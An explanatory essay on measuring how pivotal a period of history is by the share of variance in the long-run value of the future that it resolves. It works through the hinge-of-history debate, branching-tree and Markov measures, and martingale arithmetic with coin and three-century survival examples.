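# Measuring how pivotal a period of history is by the long-run uncertainty it resolves

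## What it means to say a period decides the future

The pivotality of a period of history is the share of the uncertainty about the long-run future that the period resolves. Suppose nobody can tell at the outset whether humanity will flourish for millions of years or die out early. If most of that doubt disappears in one century, because by its end humanity has either died out or reached safety, that century is highly pivotal. The idea applies standard probability theory to a debate in moral philosophy about the "hinge of history". The *Hinge of history* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defines this as a time when people have an unusually large influence on how the long-run future goes. According to the "hinge of history hypothesis", that time is now.

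### Parfit's claim

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who claimed several times over three decades that humanity was living through a decisive period. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The phrase appears in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote that science and technology had never changed the world so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, he wrote, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy.

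Parfit went further in a 2015 talk in Oxford. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, only humans could found a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and this might be the critical period for the universe as a whole. "And what's critical is that we could blow it, we could end it," he said. Parfit (2017) again put the response to threats to human survival above everything else.

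These are passing remarks. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. He found only one argument, in the talk: a single disaster, such as a large asteroid impact, could wipe out a species confined to one planet, so the risk of extinction should fall once people live on several.

MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, describes two views of history on which a period could decide the future. On the "Time of Perils" view, a name taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has the power to destroy itself but does not yet have the wisdom or the spread across planets that would make it safe. On the "Value Lock-In" view, a future technology will let whoever is then in charge fix their values in place indefinitely. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponents of this second view, expect that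 technology to be artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Since the first view concerns whether there is a long future and the second what kind of future it is, a measure meant to cover both has to consider how good the future is as well as how long it lasts.

### Two questions in one

Parfit's remarks don't distinguish the question of how much a period settles from the question of how much a single person, or a single unit of money or effort, can influence the outcome. The two are easy to confuse because a time when everything is at stake sounds like a time when it is worthwhile to act. MacAskill gives an example in which the two questions have completely different answers.

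A hunter-gatherer might have a chance to shape the entire future of the human race without knowing it or being able to find out. MacAskill grants that such a person lives at an unusually "pivotal" time. But the time is not influential in his sense, which is how much expected good a unit of resources can do when someone spends it directly, because the hunter-gatherer has no way of turning resources into that enormous value. The rest of history still depends on what they do, whatever their reasons for doing it.

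*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), the forum post that grew into the chapter, lists past times that may have set the course of later ones, including the hunter-gatherer era, the Axial Age (when today's major religions took shape), the drafting of the American constitution and the Second World War. MacAskill thinks that in almost every case the people alive knew too little to recognise their position and use it. He says some of the American founders may be an exception, since John Adams expected the new institutions to last for thousands of years and wanted to get them right from the start for that reason.

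The two questions can also have different answers because populations differ in size. Even if the twentieth century was a bigger deal than the seventeenth, as the post supposes, one altruist might still have had more direct impact in the seventeenth, when only about a fifth as many people were alive. MacAskill adds in the chapter that if the risk of extinction were high but nobody could lower it, that fact would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

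MacAskill studied the second question because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their resources now or save them for later. That choice was reasonable for his purpose, but it moved the debate away from Parfit's idea, as Mogensen's reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), shows. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis is that people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this to be true would know that humanity survives, and so would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when survival is especially uncertain and preventing extinction is especially urgent. A measure built on uncertainty is closer to Parfit on this point, because it gives a high score to a period that begins with the long-run future still uncertain.

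The terminology has been confusing too. The 2019 post used the word "hingey", and in the comments Carl Shulman, whom MacAskill credits as a particular influence, asked for something more elegant. MacAskill offered six alternatives and ran a straw poll, in which "pivotality" won with 17 of 65 votes, ahead of "criticality" with 14 and "hingeyness" with 8. Shulman also pointed out that none of the candidates captured influence per unit of resources. Whichever word people chose, they would still have to explain whether they meant the century when things get decided or the century when a little extra effort achieves the most. Another commenter proposed "leverage" for the second meaning, and it works well enough to use that word for how much effort can achieve in a period and "pivotality" for how much the period settles.

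### History as a branching tree

Drawing history as a tree helps to measure how much a period settles. The trunk is the starting point, and at each fork events can go more than one way, each with some probability. Each path from the trunk to the tip of a twig is one complete history, with a number, V, that measures how well it goes as a whole. Time runs upward, so a century is a horizontal slice through the tree. A century settles a lot if its forks lead to very different values of V, but even an eventful century settles little if its branches all lead to much the same V.

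Political scientists have used this picture for decades. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), trace the "branching tree" model to Sidney Verba's work around 1970. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some outcome of interest. Two of their warnings apply here. The first is that analysts have to name the outcome, since a period can be critical for a country's party system but not for its form of government. The second is that a crisis that ends with the old order back in place was still critical if it could have ended otherwise, so historians who study only upheavals leave out crises in which change nearly happened.

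Capoccia and Kelemen also proposed a score for how critical a juncture is, perhaps the nearest thing in that literature to a measure of pivotality:

criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end until the outcome. The first factor is about 0.33 for a decision that raises an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and about 0.05 for one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The second factor is larger when the juncture is brief and the outcome comes long afterwards. The formula was meant as an aid to thinking, and historians were not expected to calculate scores with it. Its drawback for the hinge debate is that it starts from one outcome, usually the one that happened, and works backwards. Measuring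 how open the future is requires considering all the tips of the tree at once, and counting forks that no one chooses, such as whether an asteroid hits or misses.

More recent work comes closer to treating uncertainty itself as the mark of a decisive time. In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) understand critical junctures as moments of uncertainty about institutions. They trained a classifier based on a large language model to detect this uncertainty in newspaper reports, and applied it to 11.95 million articles in the *Times* of London from 1800 to 2019. The resulting index picks up near misses, periods of high uncertainty that no formal change followed, which a search for upheavals would not find. But the index tracks how unsettled institutions looked to contemporaries, and a question can fill the newspapers for a year without mattering much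 to the state of the world a thousand years later.

### Expected value, variance and conditional expectation

We need three ideas from probability to turn the tree into numbers, and we can explain all three with a single coin toss. Let V be 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

The *expected value* of V is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a fair coin, that is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is the average that a long run of tosses would approach. The name is a little misleading, because no single toss can produce 0.5.

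The *variance* of V measures how far the outcome tends to fall from the expected value. To calculate it, we square the difference between each possible value and the expected value, then average the squares using the same probabilities. Heads is 0.5 above the expected value and tails is 0.5 below it, so both squares are 0.25 and the variance is 0.25. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and gives large differences extra weight. Once the coin has landed in full view, only one value is possible and the variance is zero.

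A bent coin shows why variance is a sensible gauge of how open a question is. If heads has probability p, the expected value is p and the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p, the probability of heads, is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as either result becomes certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a variance of only 0.09.

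The *conditional expectation* of V is its expected value recalculated given some information. Suppose the fair coin has landed under someone's hand, and a friend who peeks at it reports the result correctly 80 per cent of the time. The probability of heads, and with it the expected value of V, rises to 0.8 if the friend says heads and drops to 0.2 if the friend says tails. Before the friend speaks, the conditional expectation is itself uncertain, because nobody knows which of the two values it will take. In the tree, the friend's report corresponds to everything that happens during a period.

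### A three-century example

The simplest useful tree has three periods. Let V be 1 if humanity survives the next three centuries and 0 if it does not. The chance of surviving the first century is 0.9, the second 0.5 and the third 0.9. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short. With only two values, V ignores how good life is for the survivors, so it fits the Time of Perils better than Value Lock-In.

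Each century works like a bent coin that shows 1 for survival and 0 for extinction. V is the product of the three results, so a single 0 makes V equal to 0. The coins are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others. Real centuries may well not be independent, because people who survive a close call could learn from it or could be left too weak to face the next one.

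The tree has four tips:

| History | Probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the first century | 0.1 | 0 |
| Extinction in the second century | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0 |
| Extinction in the third century | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0 |
| Survival through all three | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 1 |

The overall chance of survival, and so the expected value of V, is 0.405. The variance of V is 0.405 × 0.595, or about 0.241. The maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.25, so at the start humanity's survival is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

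The second century is clearly the dangerous one, but the figures don't show whether anyone living in it could do much about the danger. Its survival chance could be 0.5 because of a war that a few diplomats might prevent, or because of an asteroid that no one could deflect.

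## Describing how the range of possible futures narrows

One way to judge how much a century settles is to compare the gap in value between the best and worst futures still possible at its start with the gap that remains at its end. This requires a list of possible histories and a value for each, but no probabilities.

### A tree of yearly choices

Jacobs (2020), in *A Toy Model of Hingeyness*, tried this on some very small trees. Each circle in his drawings is a year, and the number inside is that year's utility, meaning how much good it contains. Every year offers two options, which lead to different next years, until all life dies after the last row. The first tree starts with a year worth 1. People can go on to a year worth 3, followed by a last year worth 0 or 6, or to a year worth 2, followed by a last year worth 7 or 8. That makes four possible histories:

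| History | Total utility |
|---|---|
| 1, then 3, then 0 | 4 |
| 1, then 3, then 6 | 10 |
| 1, then 2, then 7 | 10 |
| 1, then 2, then 8 | 11 |

Anyone who grabs the better second year, the one worth 3, can no longer reach the best total.

Jacobs thought "hingeyness" could mean at least three things in such a tree. He used "hinge broadness" for the range of totals that people can still reach, "hinge reduction" for how much a decision narrows that range, and "hinge precipiceness" for how polarised the probabilities are between very good and very bad outcomes.

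At the start, the range runs from 4 to 11, a width of 7. No later year can have a wider range, because every history still possible then was already possible at the start. The range stays the same if the only histories that drop out lie between the best and the worst. So if the hinge of history were the time with the widest range of possible futures, we would know without studying any actual century that it was the beginning of history, perhaps tied with some later times.

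One reader suspected that this came from the way Jacobs had drawn his trees, and asked what would happen if one ending were −100. When Jacobs replaced the 0 with −100, the possible totals from the first year ran from −96 to 11, a width of 107, and those from the year worth 3 ran from −97 to 9, a width of 106. Another reader objected that utility has no natural zero, so calling it negative is meaningless. That may be right, but it doesn't affect the argument, because moving the zero point moves both ends of the range equally.

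Jacobs counts only the utility from the current year onwards, which led him to suggest a fourth quantity, "hinge shift". In his example, a year worth 10 leads to a year worth 0, and the range drops from 10–20 to 0–10 only because the 10 is now in the past. The range of V, the value of history as a whole, is 10–20 in both years.

### Why narrowing is the better candidate

The range can't grow, but it can shrink by very different amounts from one year to the next. In the first tree, choosing the year worth 2 cuts the width from 7 to 1, while choosing the year worth 3 cuts it only to 6. The final choice removes the rest. The reductions on every path add up to 7, so each decision accounts for a share of the original range. In a larger tree, Jacobs points to a step that takes the range from 203–311 to 208–311, which settles very little even though a great deal is still open.

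Durland replied with a game that shows the difference more clearly. A player sits in a room with four computers, and only computer 1 is on. It offers one option worth +5, which turns on computer 2, and another worth +3, which turns on computer 3. Computers 2 and 3 both have options worth between +1 and +10. Whatever the player does, computer 4 also turns on, with one option worth −976,000 and another worth +865,000. Then the game ends.

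If the player also uses whichever of computers 2 and 3 is on, the possible totals at the start run from −975,996 to 865,015. The first choice narrows that range from 1,841,011 to 1,841,009. Hinge broadness therefore ranks the first choice slightly above everything that follows, which is absurd. Hinge reduction gives 2 for the first choice and 1,841,000 for the choice on computer 4. Jacobs originally headed his discussion of the range "Older decisions are hingier", but he turned the heading into a question after Durland's comment.

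A reader on the forum LessWrong made a similar point with a longer tree, in which the first ten choices make no difference, producing 1,024 identical subtrees, and the eleventh completely controls the outcome. Jacobs replied that both the range and its narrowing could be as large in the tenth year as in the first, but no larger. He was right about the range but wrong about the narrowing, because all of it happens at the eleventh choice.

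The same reader then described a game that is also a problem for narrowing. Eleven people take turns to play a 0 or a 1, and each can see all the earlier moves. If the number of 1s is odd, everyone wins a prize. Both results stay possible until the last move, so all of the narrowing happens there. But if the eleventh player wants the prize, the result was never in doubt, and the last move resolves no uncertainty. The reader adds that an earlier player can decide the result if all the later players will play their favourite numbers regardless of the prize and the earlier player knows those numbers. The tree of possible moves is the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, we need to know how likely people are to make each move.

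### Comparing probability distributions

Jacobs's third quantity, polarisation, uses probability. He treats the chance of a given total as the share of paths that lead to it, adjusted if some paths are more likely than others. In his first tree, with every option equally likely, the chance of ending with the worst total is one in four. Once people have chosen the year worth 3, that chance rises to one in two, and the only other possible total is 10. The range narrows slightly, from 7 to 6, but the future becomes more polarised.

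Jacobs thinks many people have polarisation in mind when they talk about the hinge of history, meaning a time when things can go very well or very badly, with little in between. Polarisation can rise as well as fall, so it has no built-in bias towards the earliest period. But he gave no formula for it, and it describes how divided the future looks at a given moment rather than how much a period settles. A century could begin and end with the same even chance of utopia or extinction, without settling which will happen.

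A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested measuring how much a choice changes the whole probability distribution of final totals. Statisticians have many ways to measure the distance between two distributions, and the commenter thought the Wasserstein distance would be the easiest to use. Each distribution can be pictured as a pile of earth spread along a line of possible values. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves.

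In the first tree, with equal chances, choosing the year worth 3 leads to a total of 4 or 10, and choosing the year worth 2 leads to 10 or 11. To turn the first pile into the second, we move half of its earth 6 units, from 4 to 10, and the other half 1 unit, from 10 to 11. The distance is therefore ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5. In the four-computer game, the distance between the two first options is only 2, provided the player would make equally good choices on computers 2 and 3. The distance between the options on computer 4 is 1,841,000. This approach is a big improvement because it accounts for both the probabilities and the sizes of the differences.

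It still has two drawbacks for comparing periods of history. First, a fork between a certain 5 and an even gamble on 0 or 10 has a distance of 5, even though both branches are worth 5 on average and the gamble has yet to play out. Second, the distances for successive choices don't sum to the distance for the whole tree. In the first tree, each of the two choices moves the distribution by an average of 1.75, making 3.5 altogether, but the average distance from the starting distribution directly to the final outcome is only 2.625. It would therefore be hard to say what share of the whole each choice accounts for.

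### Counting the states that remain within reach

In *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*, written several years before the hinge debate, Bramson (2008) gave a more formal version of the idea that possibilities close off. He wanted to clarify terms such as "tipping point", which researchers in different fields used in different senses. His definitions apply to any system that can be written as a Markov model. Such a model has a set of states, each a complete description of the system at one moment, and a fixed probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.

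The *reach* of a state is the set of all states that the system might enter later on. Its *stretch* is the number of states in the reach. A move from one state to another is "critical behaviour" if it lowers the stretch, and Bramson gives two ways to say by how much. The *stretch-gap* is the fall in stretch divided by the total number of states in the model. The *criticality* of a move compares the stretch afterwards with the stretch just before:

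criticality = 1 − (states reachable after the move / states reachable before it)

Bramson proves that reach never increases along any path, for the same reason that the range in Jacobs's trees never widens. If the system can reach a state from its next state, it can also reach it from its present state by passing through the next one. The proof requires the possible moves to stay the same over time, and Bramson notes that the result may fail if they change.

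States in a Markov model can recur, unlike the years in a tree. If the system can go from one state to another and back, both states have the same reach, so moving between them has a criticality of zero. Even a violent revolution would therefore have zero criticality if later events could completely undo it.

In Bramson's example, a system with 33 states moves from state 21, which happens to have a stretch of 21, to state 25 and then to state 28.

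| Move | Reachable states | Stretch-gap | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 21 to state 25 | 21 to 6 | 45.45% | 0.714 |
| State 25 to state 28 | 6 to 2 | 12.12% | 0.667 |
| Both moves together | 21 to 2 | 57.58% | 0.905 |

The move to state 25 removes about 71 per cent of the states that were still reachable. (Bramson's text mistakenly gives this as the share that remains.) Stretch-gaps add, so 45.45 and 12.12 make 57.58 after rounding. Each criticality applies only to the states left by earlier moves. The move to state 28 removes 0.667 of the remaining 0.286, so the combined criticality is 0.714 + 0.667 × 0.286 = 0.905.

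The move to state 25 is almost four times as important as the move to state 28 by stretch-gap, but the two are nearly equal by criticality, which depends only on what was still possible at the time. A system with two reachable states left can lose one of them and score 0.5, even if it lost thousands of others long before. The stretch-gap is therefore more useful for finding which period did most to shape history as a whole. Criticality is closer to how decisive a moment would look to people who had just arrived at it.

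These counts are crude, but they reflect some of the system's structure. In the 33-state example, moves between regions that lead to different long-run outcomes reduce the stretch by 4 to 18 states, while moves within a region reduce it by at most 4. Bramson presents the counts as rough measures for cases where people know little about the system.

### Why counting futures misleads

Bramson acknowledges that stretch and criticality ignore probabilities, and he offers refinements that include them. One is the "tippiness" of a state. In one version, this is the average proportion of reachable end states that the system would lose in its next step, weighted by the probability of each possible step.

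The three-century example, in which humanity has a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 chance of surviving each century in turn, shows that this isn't enough. There are two end states, extinction and lasting survival. In the first century there is a 0.1 chance of losing one of the two, so the tippiness is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. In the second it is 0.5 × ½ = 0.25. The third century is certain to eliminate one end state or the other, so its tippiness is 0.5. The average narrowing of the range of V follows the same pattern:

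| Century, if humanity reaches it | Chance of survival | Average narrowing | Tippiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both measures rank the third century highest, although it is much safer than the second and exactly as dangerous as the first. It scores highly only because it comes last, when one of the two possibilities must be ruled out. Its scores would be the same even if the chance of surviving it were 0.999999. Allowing for the chance that humanity never reaches the third century reduces the problem a little, but the average narrowing is then 0.45 for both the second century and the third. These measures account for how likely each step is, but they give an end state that was almost certain not to happen the same weight as one that was almost certain to happen.

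The opposite mistake is to overlook a period that changes the odds a great deal without ruling anything out. In *Tipping Points*, Lamberson and Page (2012) describe a "contextual tip," in which a gradual change in one variable leads to a sudden jump in another. Their example is a country where human rights deteriorate until an uprising becomes possible. If an uprising was always conceivable but used to be very unlikely, the years of deterioration don't change the list of reachable futures, so a measure based on that list would miss their effect on what follows. Lamberson and Page measure tips by changes in the probability distribution over future states, which avoids this mistake.

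One possible measure is the reduction in entropy, a standard gauge of how unpredictable an outcome is. Entropy accounts for the probability of each outcome but nothing else, so a fair coin toss has the same entropy whether it decides who does the washing-up or whether humanity survives.

Counts of futures also ignore how good those futures are. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures in which humanity flourishes, all about equally good, and one in which it dies out. At the first fork, humanity has an even chance of going extinct or keeping all 1,000 good futures open. At a later fork, each of two paths keeps 500 of them open. If these futures are the end states, both forks have a tippiness of exactly 0.5, but only the first matters much to how well things go.

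The number 1,000 was arbitrary, since people can divide the future as finely as they like. Bramson illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of agent move around a grid according to who their neighbours are. A researcher could describe a state by every agent's position, by the contents of each square, or only by which agents are happy with their location. Bramson says this choice determines what the measures can reveal. Two historians who agreed about everything that might happen could still get different scores for the same century if one made finer distinctions.

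Counting options is easier to defend as a way to measure freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms about freedom has to rank sets of options only by how many they contain, a rule they themselves call a "naive principle". A person with ten dull options may be freer than a person with two excellent ones, but the hinge debate is about how well the future goes, which depends heavily on what the options are.

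A better measure has to weight every possible future by its probability and account for how much better or worse it is than the others. Splitting one future into several equally good versions with the same combined probability should not change the result. The measure also has to average over all the ways a period could have gone, so that narrowly avoided disasters count. If we want to describe a period's share of the uncertainty resolved over history, the scores of successive periods need to add up to a fixed total, as the reductions in Jacobs's trees do. The variance of V can meet all these conditions.

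## Calculating the share of variance a period resolves

We can find how much of the variance of V each period resolves by tracking the expected value of V as history unfolds. Let M(t), the running forecast, be the expected value of V given everything settled by the end of period t. The forecast starts at M(0), the ordinary expected value of V before anything has happened, and equals V after the last period.

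A period resolves a lot of variance if the running forecast is likely to move a long way during it. We take the change in the forecast over the period, square it, and average the squares over all the ways history could go, weighting each by its probability. Dividing by the variance of V turns the result into a share:

resolved variance of period t = E[(M(t) − M(t − 1))²]

pivotality of period t = resolved variance of period t / Var(V)

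E[ ] is the expected value of the quantity in brackets, and Var(V) is the variance of V. The running forecast is the figure a hypothetical observer would give if they knew the whole tree, the correct probability of every branch, and which branches history had taken so far.

### Two coins

Suppose we toss two fair coins in turn, and V is 1 if both land heads and 0 otherwise. The running forecast of V starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 1/2, because V now depends only on the second coin. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0. Either way it moves by 1/4, so the first toss resolves a variance of (1/4)² = 1/16. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the same example to introduce a theorem about how beliefs change.

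If the first toss is heads, the second moves the forecast from 1/2 to either 1 or 0, a squared change of 1/4. If the first is tails, the forecast stays at 0 whatever the second toss is. Each case has probability 1/2, so the average squared change is 1/2 × 1/4 = 2/16.

Together the tosses resolve 3/16, which is the whole variance of V, since p(1 − p) = 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The first toss has a pivotality of one third, and the second has a pivotality of two thirds.

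The second toss resolves twice as much variance as the first, even though a tail on either coin ruins the result. The second toss is only half as likely to matter, but when it does, it moves the forecast twice as far as the first toss did. Squaring that movement makes it count four times as much, and half of four is two.

### Why the pieces add up

The two pieces added up to the variance of V, and this is true of any tree. Call the changes in the running forecast D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₙ, one for each period. The forecast starts at its expected value and ends at V, so the changes must cover the distance between them:

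V − M(0) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

If we square both sides and average over all possible histories, the left side becomes the variance of V. The right side becomes the sum of the average squares of the changes, plus twice the average product of each pair of different changes, such as D₁ × D₂.

Those products all average zero. Take an earlier change and a later one, and stand at the moment when the later period begins. The earlier change is by then a fixed number. The later change could still go either way, but its average is zero, because the forecast is already the average of all the values it might move to. A fixed number multiplied by something that averages zero also averages zero. Since this holds at every fork where the later period could begin, it holds overall, and only the squares remain:

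Var(V) = E[D₁²] + E[D₂²] + … + E[Dₙ²]

In the coin example, a first head raises the forecast by 1/4, and the second toss then changes it by +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability. The product of the two changes is +1/8 or −1/8, which averages to zero. After a first tail, the second change is 0, so the product is also 0.

Statisticians call changes like these uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. The two changes in the coin example are uncorrelated but not independent, because a tail on the first toss guarantees that the second won't change the forecast. The proof therefore holds even if centuries affect one another, provided that the probabilities in the tree reflect those effects.

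A martingale is a series whose next change always averages zero, given everything so far. Successive good forecasts of a single event should form one, because a forecaster who expects to be more optimistic next week ought to be more optimistic now. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that this holds for any well-calibrated series of probability forecasts in which each forecast still uses the information behind the earlier ones. They credit Nordhaus with the corresponding result that revisions to forecasts of a single number average zero and are uncorrelated.

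The proof also works from any fork in the middle of history, so the variance remaining at that fork equals the expected sum of the squared changes still to come. A period's resolved variance therefore equals the average fall in remaining variance from the period's beginning to its end. This gives a second way to calculate resolved variance and a check on the first.

The sum also makes it easy to combine periods. The resolved variance of a century is the total for its ten decades, however unequal they are. Absolute changes, the obvious alternative to squares, would not allow this. If we toss the two coins in turn, the average absolute change is 1/4 on each toss, or 1/2 altogether. If we treat both tosses as one period, the forecast goes from 1/4 to 1 a quarter of the time and to 0 the rest of the time, an average change of only 3/8. Augenblick and Rabin point out that with enough tiny steps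 the sum of absolute changes can grow without limit. With squares, the single period gives 1/4 × 9/16 + 3/4 × 1/16 = 3/16, exactly as before. (Reductions in entropy add up over time in a similar way.)

### The three centuries

In the three-century example, where humanity's chances of surviving each century in turn are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the running forecast starts at 0.405. If humanity survives the first century, the forecast rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If humanity dies out, it falls to 0 and stays there. The first century therefore resolves

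0.9 × (0.45 − 0.405)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.405)² = 0.0018225 + 0.0164025 = 0.018225.

Most of this comes from extinction, the less likely outcome. Survival is nine times as probable, but extinction moves the forecast nine times as far, so its squared change is 81 times as large.

Humanity reaches the second century with probability 0.9. The forecast then moves from 0.45 to either 0.9 or 0, a squared change of 0.2025 in both cases, so the expected squared change for the second century is 0.9 × 0.2025 = 0.18225. Humanity reaches the third century with probability 0.45. The forecast then moves from 0.9 to 1 with probability 0.9, or to 0 with probability 0.1. The average squared change is 0.09, so the expected squared change for the third century is 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405.

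| Century | Chance of reaching it | Forecast on arrival | Forecast if humanity survives it | Resolved variance | Pivotality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.018225 | 7.6% |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.18225 | 75.6% |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0405 | 16.8% |

The total is 0.240975, which matches the variance of V.

The second century is the most pivotal by a wide margin, as it should be. It is more surprising that the third century resolves over twice as much as the first, since both carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The difference comes from the dangerous century between them. People who get through the first century have secured only a 45 per cent chance of lasting survival, so the gap between surviving that century and dying out in it is 0.45. By the third century the gap is 1, because survival then settles the matter for good. Against this, humanity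 has only a 45 per cent chance of reaching the third century at all. So the same factor of 0.45 counts against both centuries, but it reduces the size of the first century's forecast changes, which we square, and only the probability of the third century's. Each century resolves

(chance of reaching it) × p(1 − p) × (chance of surviving all later centuries)²,

where p is the chance of surviving the century itself. For the first century that is 1 × 0.09 × 0.45², and for the third it is 0.45 × 0.09 × 1².

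Later periods therefore resolve more variance than equally dangerous earlier ones. If every century has the same survival chance p, each resolves 1/p times as much as the one before, or about 11 per cent more when p = 0.9. The century with even odds would resolve 68 per cent of the variance if it came first and 84 per cent if it came last, although the overall chance of survival would be the same. Anyone who objects to this could use shares that ignore the order of events, but order is part of what people mean when they say that one century settled a question that earlier centuries had left open.

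The advantage is also much smaller than the one late periods had when we measured how much the range of possible futures narrowed. With a survival chance of 0.999999, the third century would have a pivotality of only about two parts in a million.

Measuring variance also works in two other cases where simple counting failed. A fork that leads only to equally good futures, however many there are, doesn't change the running forecast, so it resolves no variance. In the game where eleven players win a prize if the number of 1s they play is odd, the variance each move resolves depends on how the players behave. If they all choose by tossing a fair coin, the chance of winning stays at one half until the eleventh move, which resolves all the variance. If the observer can predict every choice except the fourth player's, the fourth move resolves it all.

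### Remaining variance can rise

A period can leave the future more uncertain. In the coin example, the variance starts at 3/16. After one head it rises to 1/4, because the result now depends on a single fair toss. After one tail it falls to 0. The average of 1/4 and 0 is 1/8, or 2/16, so the remaining variance falls by 1/16 on average, which is the amount the first toss resolves.

The same thing happens in the first of the three centuries. The variance starts at 0.240975 and rises to 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 if humanity survives the century. On average it still falls, to 0.9 × 0.2475 = 0.22275, because there is a 10% chance that the century ends in extinction, which leaves no uncertainty.

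Augenblick and Rabin give an example with the same structure, in which a politician wins an election only by getting through three weeks without a gaffe. (They label the weekly chance of a gaffe as a quarter, but their figures fit a half.) If there are no gaffes, the chance of winning rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1. The remaining variance rises from 7/64 to 12/64 to 16/64 over the first two weeks, then falls to 0 in the third. Averaged over all possible campaigns, the three weeks resolve variance of 1/64, 2/64 and 4/64. Each week resolves twice as much as the week before, as the 1/p rule predicts for p = 1/2.

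The remaining variance can't rise on average, because its average fall equals an average of squares, which can't be negative. So every period has a pivotality of at least zero, even one that leaves its survivors less sure of the future than people were before it. Anyone who judges a past century only by the uncertainty it left behind would miss this, because the calculation also includes the branches that ended badly.

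### Suspense and surprise

The variance a period resolves on average may differ greatly from how far the forecast moves when the period arrives. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) name these two quantities in *Suspense and Surprise*, a theory of why people enjoy mystery novels and sport. A moment has more suspense if the audience's beliefs in the next period have a higher variance across everything that could happen, and more surprise if the audience's beliefs have just moved further.

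They illustrate this with the semi-finals of the 2011 US Open in tennis. Assuming the server wins any point with probability 0.64, they work out each player's chance of winning the match after every point, and what it would have been if the point had gone the other way. Federer had several match points against Djokovic and lost, so the chances swung widely and could easily have swung differently. Nadal dominated Murray from the start, and few points could have changed the chances much. The actual path of the chances is enough to calculate surprise, but calculating suspense also requires the paths the match didn't take.

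*The critical moment is coming*, by Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019), writes suspense as a simple sum. For each thing that could happen next, we square the change it would make to the current belief, multiply by its probability and add up the results. Applied to the running forecast, this is the variance that a period resolves as seen by someone who has just arrived at it. If we average it over all the forks where the period might begin, we get the resolved variance as seen from the start of history. (Ely and colleagues usually take a square root as well, because they assume that audiences prefer suspense in steady doses, but the roots would not add up to the variance of V.)

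For the three centuries, with surprise also measured by the squared change, the figures are:

| Century | Suspense on arrival | Resolved variance seen from the start | Surprise if humanity survives it | Surprise if humanity dies out in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.018225 | 0.018225 | 0.002025 | 0.164025 |
| Second | 0.2025 | 0.18225 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.0405 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

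Suppose humanity survives all three centuries, and a historian estimates how pivotal each one was from how much the forecast actually changed. The squared changes add up to 0.214525, of which the first century accounts for 0.9 per cent, the second for 94.4 per cent and the third for 4.7 per cent. The true shares are 7.6, 75.6 and 16.8 per cent. The historian underrates the two safer centuries because the disasters that would have moved the forecast a long way didn't happen. Every surviving historian faces this same problem of near misses.

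The problem gets worse when the danger is spread over many periods. Augenblick and Rabin consider a politician who has to avoid a gaffe every day of a very long campaign and has an even chance overall. If the politician wins, the observer's belief has risen in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. The same happens if humanity faces 100 equally dangerous centuries and has an even chance of surviving them all. The variance of V is 0.25, but on the path where humanity survives, the squared changes add up to only about 0.0026. Nearly all the movement occurs in histories that end in extinction. The survivors would find no dramatic century in their records, even though they had only an even chance of surviving.

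For the 2008 Democratic presidential nomination, Ely and colleagues had the daily price of a security that would pay out if Obama beat Clinton. This gave them one path of beliefs but no information about where the price might have gone instead, so they could calculate surprise but not suspense. Anyone studying the long-run future from the historical record has the same problem, because the record contains only one path. The other possible paths have to come from a model or from someone's judgement.

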